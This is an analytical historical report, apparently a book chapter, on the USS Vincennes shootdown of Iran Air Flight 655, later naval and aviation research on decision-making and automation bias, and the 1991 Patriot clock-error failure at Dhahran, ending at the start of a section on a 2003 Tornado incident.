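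American challenges were already disrupting civil traffic. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and had a near miss with another airliner. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the area, but only 2 of the 150 aircraft that American ships challenged in the month to 2 July were commercial, while 125 were Iranian military aircraft. A crew with that experience would expect any aircraft it had reason to challenge to be military.

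There were also specific reasons to expect a fighter. American and Iranian forces had fought a day-long battle on 18 April, and in late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport on the Strait of Hormuz. F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since 25 June, and on 1 and 2 July the patrol began at about 07:00 GMT. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend of 4 July. An F-14 was therefore a reasonable first guess for the aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT on 3 July.

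### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the navy's most advanced combat system, which could track hundreds of aircraft at once. That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats alongside the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. One of the boats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter at 06:15, and the Vincennes opened fire at 06:43. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the navy's history office, reports that Captain Will Rogers had followed the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders. The admiral who approved the gunfire did not know this. The pursuit took the Vincennes to within a mile of the centre line of a civil airway, so an airliner on that route would fly almost straight at it.

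The Fogarty inquiry combined the ship's data tapes with testimony to produce a timeline. Times here are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The Vincennes's radar detected it 47 miles away at an altitude of 900 feet. The computer gave it track number 4474, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy".

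At 06:48 the identification supervisor checked the airline schedule and found no match. Cox attributes this partly to the dim light, the difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had detected the same aircraft and reported it over the data link as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept the number 4131.

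At 06:49 the Vincennes began sending warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later it began sending them on the civil distress frequency too. Nobody answered any of them. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox gives seven and three.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was sending code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and might be an F-14. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, though the operator there denied it. Someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. In the same minute, a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

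At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the officer directing air defence told the task force's headquarters that an F-14 was approaching. He said the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The task force commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data to check the identification, so his agreement did not corroborate it. On the Vincennes, another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

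At 06:52 the aircraft was 20 miles away, and Rogers held his fire, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals of the kind an attacking fighter might send out.

Rogers heard correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was roughly 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was relaying track data over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer directing air defence passed these reports on to Rogers as fact without looking at the altitude on his console.

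Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Two missiles left the ship at 06:54:22, and the first hit the airliner 21 seconds later, 8 miles away at 13,500 feet. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14.

### A climb on the tapes, a descent in the reports

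The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit and transmitted Mode III code 6760 throughout. The crew of the Sides saw the same pattern on their own equipment, but the Vincennes's crew remembered something different.

| Distance from the Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
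| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700; 7,800; 11,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800; 10,000 and descending |

Some of these memories probably date from after the missile hit the airliner. An altitude of 7,800 feet recurs in the testimony and in the ship's first full report. The airliner fell through that altitude about half a minute after the hit, and Fogarty concluded that one man who gave the figure was remembering the wreckage. Memories from after the hit cannot explain the reports of a descent that Rogers heard before he fired.

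Fogarty suggested that those reports arose because the coordinator read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or because he confused the two figures himself. The details fit this explanation well. By Crist's account, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. If people hear "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet when the numbers are miles, any approaching aircraft will seem to descend at that rate. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. His other alarming report, that the aircraft was speeding up, was correct, but the increase was small, from 371 knots at 16 miles to 385 at 10.

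### The military code

A Mode II reply from the aircraft itself would have been strong evidence that it was military, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with that mode. The identification supervisor read the code from a separate box for querying transponders. The box accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate, which did not follow the selected aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner when it took off but left the gate near the airport for almost 90 seconds as it flew on. The box could therefore have displayed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

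An aircraft on the ground 47 miles away should have been below the ship's radio horizon, but that day layers of air over the Gulf were bending signals along the surface, an effect called ducting. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. Cox considers an F-14 most likely.

The inquiry raised a second possibility, that someone misread the box. An Iranian C-130 was sending code 11 in Mode I, which looks a little like code 1100 in Mode II. But the C-130 took off at about the time the ship fired its missiles, four minutes after the supervisor's announcement. This explanation works only if the C-130's crew had switched on the transponder well before take-off, as the airliner's crew had.

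The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. After the announcement, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he kept calling it an F-14. Two other men remembered seeing Mode II on their consoles at about that time, though the tapes contain no such reply. They may have remembered seeing something they had only heard.

Crowe argued that the error was not critical because an attacker could use a civil code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done in April, and the aircraft would still have counted as "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. He may be right about the rules, but he underrates the label's effect on the people in the room. Once it was in place, only one of them is on record as suggesting that the aircraft was commercial.

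### What happened to track number 4474

Rogers later explained the descent differently. Dotterway described this explanation after interviewing him. It depends on how ships shared track numbers over their data link, Link 11.

Each ship had its own block of track numbers, so that others could tell which ship had reported a track. The Vincennes had the block from 4400 to 4576 and gave the airliner 4474. The Sides should have used a number between 3400 and 3576, but it first reported the aircraft as 4130, dropped off the link, and reported it again as 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly correlated the two ships' reports, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Inside the computer, the airliner kept a single storage number from detection to impact, but operators could not see it. They got no alert that the number on their displays had changed.

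Meanwhile the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and passed this track to the Vincennes. The A-6 was more than 100 miles away and, by Rogers's account, descending.

An operator could look up a track by selecting its symbol on the screen, which would bring up the right aircraft whatever its number, or by typing the number. According to Rogers, when the airliner was about 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number and told him that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and descending at 459 knots, but those figures were for the A-6 rather than the airliner.

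The tapes support part of this story. They contain the change of number, the Manchester's report of 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft, and one look-up of 4474 during the minute from 06:52. The display of the operator who looked it up would have shown an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots, close to what Rogers remembered. The tapes do not contain his question. The evidence for it is what he said in later interviews, when he had an interest in an explanation other than his crew's confusion. The navy could not recover data from his console.

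Dotterway also looked for the A-6 in the crew's recollections, but the statistics are less convincing than they look. Dotterway discards two of the 18 remembered altitudes as out of place and seven because they are close to the airliner's true altitude. The remaining nine decrease over time, with a correlation of −0.84, and Dotterway takes them as sightings of a second aircraft. But removing the memories that match a climb makes it much easier to find a descent in the rest. Two of the nine place the aircraft 6 miles away, closer than the airliner came before the missile hit, so they fit the falling wreckage better. Another comes from a man who had only heard about the drop and whose console did not display altitude.

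The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The recorded look-up lasted five seconds, and track 4474 left the system 40 seconds later. It was therefore gone by about 06:53:45, roughly when the altitude reports on the voice circuit first went wrong. The coordinator who made those reports recalled that the aircraft's track number had changed to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away, so he had little reason to look up the old number.

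Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but Rogers's claim concerns 4474, so Fogarty's opinion does not settle the matter. Most likely, the renumbering happened and may have prompted the idea of a descent at 20 miles, while the later, more insistent reports had another cause. Cox goes beyond the evidence by presenting the wrong-aircraft explanation as established fact.

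### The captain who thought it was harmless

Commander David Carlson of the Sides had the same aircraft on his radar and heard the Vincennes call it an F-14. According to Cox, he ordered radio warnings and then pointed his missile radar at the aircraft. A military pilot with a radar-warning receiver would probably have reacted, but the aircraft flew on. It climbed gradually and sent out no signals typical of an F-14, so Carlson judged it to be an airliner.

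His reasons in the Fogarty report are a little different. The aircraft's course would not bring it close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, there were no fighter radar signals, and earlier flights had proved harmless. Most of these are reasons to think the aircraft was no threat to the Sides even if it was an F-14. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but that officer did not recall hearing this.

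Carlson did not transmit his view because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. The Vincennes did have better data, but its captain, Rogers, was not using them. The Sides had a separate radar and a crew that was not in a gun battle, so it could have given Rogers an independent assessment, which in this case would have contradicted his own.

The Vincennes did not complete the radar test that Carlson had used. Rogers ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, and one operator pressed the request button more than 20 times, but the officer who had to authorise it never finished the sequence. The tapes show no such radar assigned to the airliner until after Rogers had turned the firing key. Yet the officer directing air defence believed that the aircraft had veered towards the Montgomery after the order. He seems to have seen a reaction to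 the radar, although no beam was on the aircraft and its course barely changed.

### Stress, software or distrust of the machine

The navy's main explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit that expectation. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested this after Fogarty asked for their help, though they arrived after the hearings had ended. The coordinator's response to his second transponder query is good evidence for it, because he had run a sensible check and its result did not change his mind. Fogarty also recommended research on stress in modern warships, and a navy research programme followed.

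Scenario fulfilment is not a full explanation, because it could account for almost any mistake that suggested an attack and does not predict a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Confusing range with altitude does predict that figure, and expectation then helps explain why nobody questioned it. Three others supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached their conclusion independently. All four were listening to the same voice circuit, so their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single report.

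In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause much earlier, arguing that the way the armed forces buy software leads to accidents. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence, and users give feedback only when changes are too expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he had argued, to the point of screaming at his boss, for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. RCA left it out, so operators had to work out the trend themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. By Jaffe's account, the navy met with the contractor only once to discuss the software specification, for a few hours.

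Jaffe's memories may owe something to hindsight, but Congress's auditors conducted the interviews for their critical report on the testing of Aegis and other systems between September 1987 and March 1988, before the airliner was destroyed. Ding draws on that report and on later accounts of the trials, in which crews could often guess when a test target would come and from where. The Vincennes's crew had no such help in telling a threat from a passing airliner.

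Several of the inquiry's findings support Ding, although Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not display altitude. Fogarty recommended adding it, and Crowe also wanted the screens to show the words "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also asked the navy to find a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. In the last two minutes, the officer at the air-defence console kept pressing "engage" and receiving the message "select weapon".

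The error also had causes other than design. Several consoles showed the correct altitude, and Crist wrote that a quick glance would have corrected the error. He also blamed the way Rogers had arranged his crew. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where that officer also had to handle radio traffic with headquarters, and a less experienced officer had taken over the air-defence console. This removed a second check on the coordinator's reports. An indicator on the large screen would have helped even when nobody thought to check the consoles.

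Lauren Kahn and her co-authors see the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine output. Fogarty's view that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone fits this reading. But most of the senior officers never looked at the data, so they could not have rejected it. The officer directing air defence, who trusted colleagues he knew and did not consult the display, told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The crew also put too much faith in another machine, the box with the Mode II reading, and in the "F-14" tag that someone had typed into the system because of it. A general instruction to trust the machine more would not have helped them decide which display to believe.

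Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, while Crist thought that the last such report might have been pivotal. The rest of Rogers's evidence favours Crist's view, because most of it would have looked the same for an airliner, and a descent towards the ship was one of the few reports that pointed clearly to an attack. The aircraft was heading for the ship because the ship was almost in the middle of the airway. The task force's own briefing for arriving ships had pointed out that airliners could not be expected to answer on the military frequency. The pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either, since he was busy with the climb and talking to air traffic controllers. The Vincennes could not easily join that conversation, because it had only one suitable radio and retuning it could take an hour.

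Rogers also had reason not to wait much longer. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10. He had already let the aircraft come from 20 miles to about 11 in the hope of better information, but what he received was wrong. Suppose the only aim is to minimize expected deaths, and that holding fire against an attacker would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, while shooting down an airliner would kill 290. A captain should then fire only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 89%. Crowe applied a very different standard, writing that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came".

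Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, because ships' crews were unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. This would make airliners easier to recognise without asking captains to accept a greater risk of an attack like the one on the Stark. It would offer less protection if attackers started flying at the same height.

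## Laboratory studies of operators and alarms, 1990 to 2010

After the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through the 1990s and tested naval officers at simulated consoles. In the same years, aviation psychologists measured what people do when an automatic aid is wrong, mostly with students as subjects. The experimenters controlled what their subjects saw, so they did not have to reconstruct it as investigators of a real incident do, and they could run the same situation many times with one thing changed.

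### What experienced officers got wrong

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes how the TADMUS researchers first measured officers' performance with their existing displays. Six pairs of officers, each a captain and a tactical action officer (who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf), worked in a mock-up of an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. Other navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest among the background traffic. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so an aircraft might approach and ignore warnings for several reasons.

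The raters counted an average of 14 errors, apparently per run, that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The pairs carried out only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as giving no warning or doing nothing when an approaching aircraft came close enough to fire. The raters recorded only two wrongful attacks, both on F-1 fighters, the type that had hit the Stark. In both cases they objected to skipped steps, such as a warning, and not necessarily to the decision to fire. Under heavy load, these officers failed far more often by not acting, as the Stark's crew had, than by attacking wrongly, as the Vincennes's crew had.

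Some of the errors reflected a conflict in the rules. Many of the wrong warnings went to aircraft still in their own country's airspace. Johnston, Paris and Smith explain in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that crews had to wait until an aircraft left that airspace before warning it. Near a coast, however, the aircraft could often fire before leaving, so waiting could expose the ship.

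Other errors were failures of memory. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another. The Vincennes's crew made, or may have made, each of these mistakes during a gun battle. The officers in the laboratory were not under fire, which suggests that fear is not needed to explain the mistakes and that a crowded picture and a display without history may be enough.

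### How officers judge an aircraft

The decision threshold requires an officer to estimate a probability and compare two possible losses. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied experts at work, concluded that they rarely decide this way. In his recognition-primed decision model, an expert matches the features of a situation to a type remembered from experience. The expert then recalls plausible goals, cues to watch, what should happen next and an action that has worked before. If the case is familiar, the expert takes that action at once. In a harder case, they first imagine carrying it out, and if they find problems, they adjust it or consider the next most typical action. They consider options one at a time and choose the first that is good enough.

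Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) studied decisions made in the command centres of Aegis cruisers. Hutchins and colleagues report that the study covered 14 real incidents and 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was going on. The officers made about 87% of those judgements by matching features and 13% by constructing a story that made sense of missing or contradictory facts. The other 80 decisions were about what to do, and the officers compared several options in only 5% of them. They intended only 20 of the 80 to end the incident. The rest were meant to gain a better position, manage resources or, in 14 cases, get more information.

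These percentages depend on how the analysts classified each decision. They also measure how common recognition is, not how often it is correct, and it can be wrong, as it was for the men who identified Flight 655 as an F-14.

Liebhaber and Feher studied which cues officers use to judge an aircraft. The officers had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. They drew on 18 cues, but each officer typically used between 6 and 13 for one aircraft. The six most heavily weighted were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a civil air route, and radar emissions. The weights were based on how often and how early officers consulted each cue, so a high weight shows that officers habitually used a cue, not that the cue is reliable. For Flight 655, the crew believed that the first three cues on that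 list all pointed to a military aircraft.

An officer first guessed what an aircraft was, such as an airliner, and compared it with a template of expected values, for instance an altitude above 20,000 feet. The better the aircraft fitted the template, the lower the threat rating. An unexpected value for one of the six main cues could change the rating even if everything else fitted. Looking at more cues did not raise or lower the rating.

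The researchers found no evidence that officers switched templates when data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36% of cases with an unexpected value, the officers explained the value in a way that fit the template. This can be sensible, since an airliner as low as 8,000 feet may have just taken off. But it can also lead officers to keep a wrong first guess, whether it was "airliner" or "fighter".

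Earlier experiments cited by Liebhaber and Feher found that the order in which information arrived affected the judgements of navy officers and of Army officers from Patriot units. The order should not matter, because if one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by ten and another halves them, the result is the same whichever arrives first.

Liebhaber and Feher also wrote a program that rated threats by the officers' own rules. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings. This correlation measures agreement rather than accuracy, because a program that copies the officers' judgement well will also copy their mistakes.

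### A display built around recognition

The TADMUS designers chose to support the officers' way of thinking and leave the decision to them. The main distinction in Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* is between a status display, which shows the situation, and a command display, which gives an instruction without reasons. Officers in earlier trials had wanted to see the raw data before engaging anything, so the prototype was mostly a status display.

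One panel plotted an aircraft's past height and distance as a line, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's own. An officer could see a climb or descent without remembering earlier numbers. Another panel marked the earliest and latest times for each planned response. A third listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions an officer had to make to reach either conclusion, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon.

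Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype on eight expert pairs. Each pair ran two scenarios with the prototype beside the usual displays and two with the usual displays alone, in varying order. With the prototype, the pairs identified more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical, early in a scenario and halfway through. The difference disappeared by the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. With the prototype, the pairs were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and the teams spent less time passing basic sensor data by voice.

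These are improvements in avoiding missed threats. Morrison and colleagues don't report how many harmless aircraft were attacked, so their experiment doesn't show whether the display would prevent another Flight 655. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but these ratings were their opinions after using it.

The researchers had also predicted that officers with a better picture would wait longer before taking provocative steps, such as pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft. They found no difference. Several of their experts then argued that such steps were a poor measure, because a captain who is sure of the picture may reasonably never take them. They may be right, but then the experiment could not settle whether the display helped officers wait.

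The results also call for caution because the score for defensive actions came from a modified version of an index, and getting raters to agree on the original had been a major challenge, according to Johnston and colleagues. The researchers also could not test the panels separately, so nobody knows which of them helped. They dropped a panel that compared an aircraft with typical threats because officers disliked it. The revised display added an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, steady or falling, which was close to what Jaffe had wanted from RCA.

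### When the aid is wrong

TADMUS left officers to interpret the data. Many cockpit systems instead monitor the instruments and announce what the pilot should do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had such an aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment at greater length.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge's needle entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a false instruction on 6.

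| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 59% | 97% |
| 6 with a false instruction from the aid | 35% | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. Following such a recommendation is called a commission error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two terms for AI systems.

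On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain the errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it, even though the totals appear to give those without it full marks for the six false instructions. The published abstract states that students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by an average of about 52 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, an aid that failed on more than one event in five would lower overall accuracy. This calculation counts every event equally, so an aid that handled routine traffic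 well but failed on the only hostile aircraft would still get a good score.

In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in their errors. The word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help, and neither did training that told students they must check. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut the number of false instructions that students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. The second student in each pair had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment does not rule out that an unoccupied observer would catch more errors, though few people in a combat information centre are unoccupied.

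People can also make too little use of an aid. In a later experiment, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged every signal themselves with advice from an aid that also gave its degree of certainty. An aid this sensitive would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. The participants gained so little from it that their results approached those of the least efficient model of combining two opinions. Pairs of people worked together far better. The task may explain the difference from the students in the simulator, who had a target to follow and did not have to look at the gauges because of the aid. People who have to examine every signal anyway may have already formed an opinion by the time they consider the advice.

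### False alarms and misses

Frequent false alarms change people's behaviour differently from frequent misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* separates these effects using the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent and getting on with other work. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance.

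Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens used simulated drones to study how pilots respond to unreliable automated alerts. In a 2005 experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave groups of pilots no aid, a perfect aid or an aid that was right only 60% of the time, and tracked where they looked. In a 2006 paper, Dixon and Wickens reported that false alarms made people slower to respond to alerts, while misses made them watch the raw data more closely and do worse on their other tasks.

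The two effects were not fully separate. In a 2007 experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that an aid with many misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but one with many false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and hurt overall performance more. This is probably because false alarms interrupt people, so they notice every one, but they may never learn of a miss.

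The loss of compliance is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Some of it is reasonable, because if one alarm in a hundred is real, an operator who finishes another task before responding will nearly always be right. But the real alarm sounds the same as the other 99, so it will get the same slow response.

The evidence that more informative alarms help is mixed. Colcombe, in a dissertation on alerts for conflicts between aircraft, found that frequent false alarms worsened tracking and memory in the task that people were doing at the same time. Alerts with three levels instead of two did not reduce these effects. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, pointed out that earlier comparisons of graded and yes-or-no alarms had used only systems with many false alarms and none that missed too much.

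Wickens and Dixon also estimated, from 20 studies they pooled in 2007, that people would do better without an aid that is less than about 70% reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold near 75% and adds that people often keep depending on aids that fall below it. Both figures are close to the 80% that the results of Skitka and colleagues imply.

Applying such a figure to missile warning would be a mistake. "Reliability" here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, which is a poor measure of an alarm when attacks are rare. If an attack occurs in one watch period in 10,000, a broken alarm that never sounds is 99.99% reliable. The experiments used events common enough for students to meet dozens of them in an hour.

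### Showing doubt and age

If operators misjudge how far to trust a symbol, the display could show how uncertain it is. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which Army intelligence analysts became less inclined to favour evidence for their first theory when the display made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were. In 2002, Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz tested symbols that blurred more as an object's identity became less certain. People sorting friendly from hostile objects did at least as well with the blurred symbols alone as with printed probabilities.

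The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to a number for threat, because they thought a number implied a precision the judgement did not have. But a captain who needs to know whether the probability of an attack is above 10% or above 60% can't tell from "medium", and two officers may understand the word differently.

In a combat identification experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated infantry aid that worked like identification friend or foe (IFF) and marked soldiers who did not answer its signal as "unknown". They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants the figure. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did. This supports giving crews a figure for the aid's overall reliability, but crews also need to know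 whether a particular reading is good.

TADMUS dealt with the age of data only in passing. The prototype listed the time of each alert. Morrison and colleagues explain that the revised version gave the alert's age instead, because officers wanted to know it and would otherwise have had to work it out. They had not tested this change when they described it, and it applied only to alerts. On the map, a symbol's colour and shape showed identity and threat, so a position several seconds old could look as current as a fresh one.

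### From students to combat crews

Professionals have made some of the same errors as students in joystick experiments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone did not justify doing so.

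In another test of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to reduce errors with instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable, but the instructions had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered cues that had not been there, much as two men on the Vincennes remembered a military code that is not on the tapes.

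These effects probably run in the same direction in combat crews, but their size may differ. The students could always check a gauge they knew was correct, which an air-defence crew cannot do. When the screen and a colleague disagree, either may be wrong, so ignoring the automation is not necessarily better. TADMUS came closer to the real task, with experienced officers and ambiguous aircraft, but it tested only six pairs in one experiment and eight in the other.

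The pace of the experiments was also unrealistic. The TADMUS officers handled 11 to 14 contacts of interest in 25 minutes, while American ships in the Gulf challenged about five aircraft a day in the month before the Vincennes fired. The aid in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues failed 12 times in little more than an hour, which gave students a chance to learn that it could be wrong. A crew may serve for months without seeing its system make a serious error, and could well check it less often than the students did.

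## Patriot batteries and their supervisors, 1991 to 2003

A Patriot battery, part of the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, depends on one radar and one computer. In automatic mode, the computer labels an object and fires at it unless the crew intervenes. In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery.

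### A clock error at Dhahran

Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and to operate for only a few hours at one site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about 3,750 mph. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure at Dhahran to how the computer handled time.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it will be next. The system then processes echoes only from a small region around that point, called the range gate, and counts an object inside it as a Scud. Patriot's computer placed the gate, whereas on the Vincennes an operator had left a range gate in the wrong place.

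The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew last switched it on. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a stored value cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million, so the converted time was about 0.34 seconds too low.

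| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives for a Scud, the last shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift would have made the system lose its target, which happened once the gate was off by half, or about 137 metres.

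A slow clock does no harm if every reading is slow by the same amount, because the prediction depends on the interval between two readings. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had corrected the conversion in only some parts of the software. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled. As with an unknown latency, the radar looked for the missile where it would have been at a different moment.

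The Army had two weeks' notice of the problem. On 11 February 1991 its Patriot office received Israeli recordings in which the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders made no such recordings because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Officials released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it lost its targets, although the Israeli data implied about 20 hours. On 21 February they sent users a message warning of "very long run times" but gave no number, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to cause the problem.

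When the Scud arrived on 25 February, Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. By GAO's extrapolation, it had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 of those hours. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the corrected software had reached Saudi Arabia the day before the attack. GAO says it reached Dhahran the day after the attack, and both dates may be right. Even without the new software, the crew could have prevented the problem by restarting the system every eight hours, which would have set the clock back to zero. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so the battery would have been out of operation for about 0.3% of the time.

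The system had filtered the Scud out, so the crew had no target to accept or reject. Watching the screen more closely would not have helped, because the Scud had no label for them to question. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software.

### The Tornado

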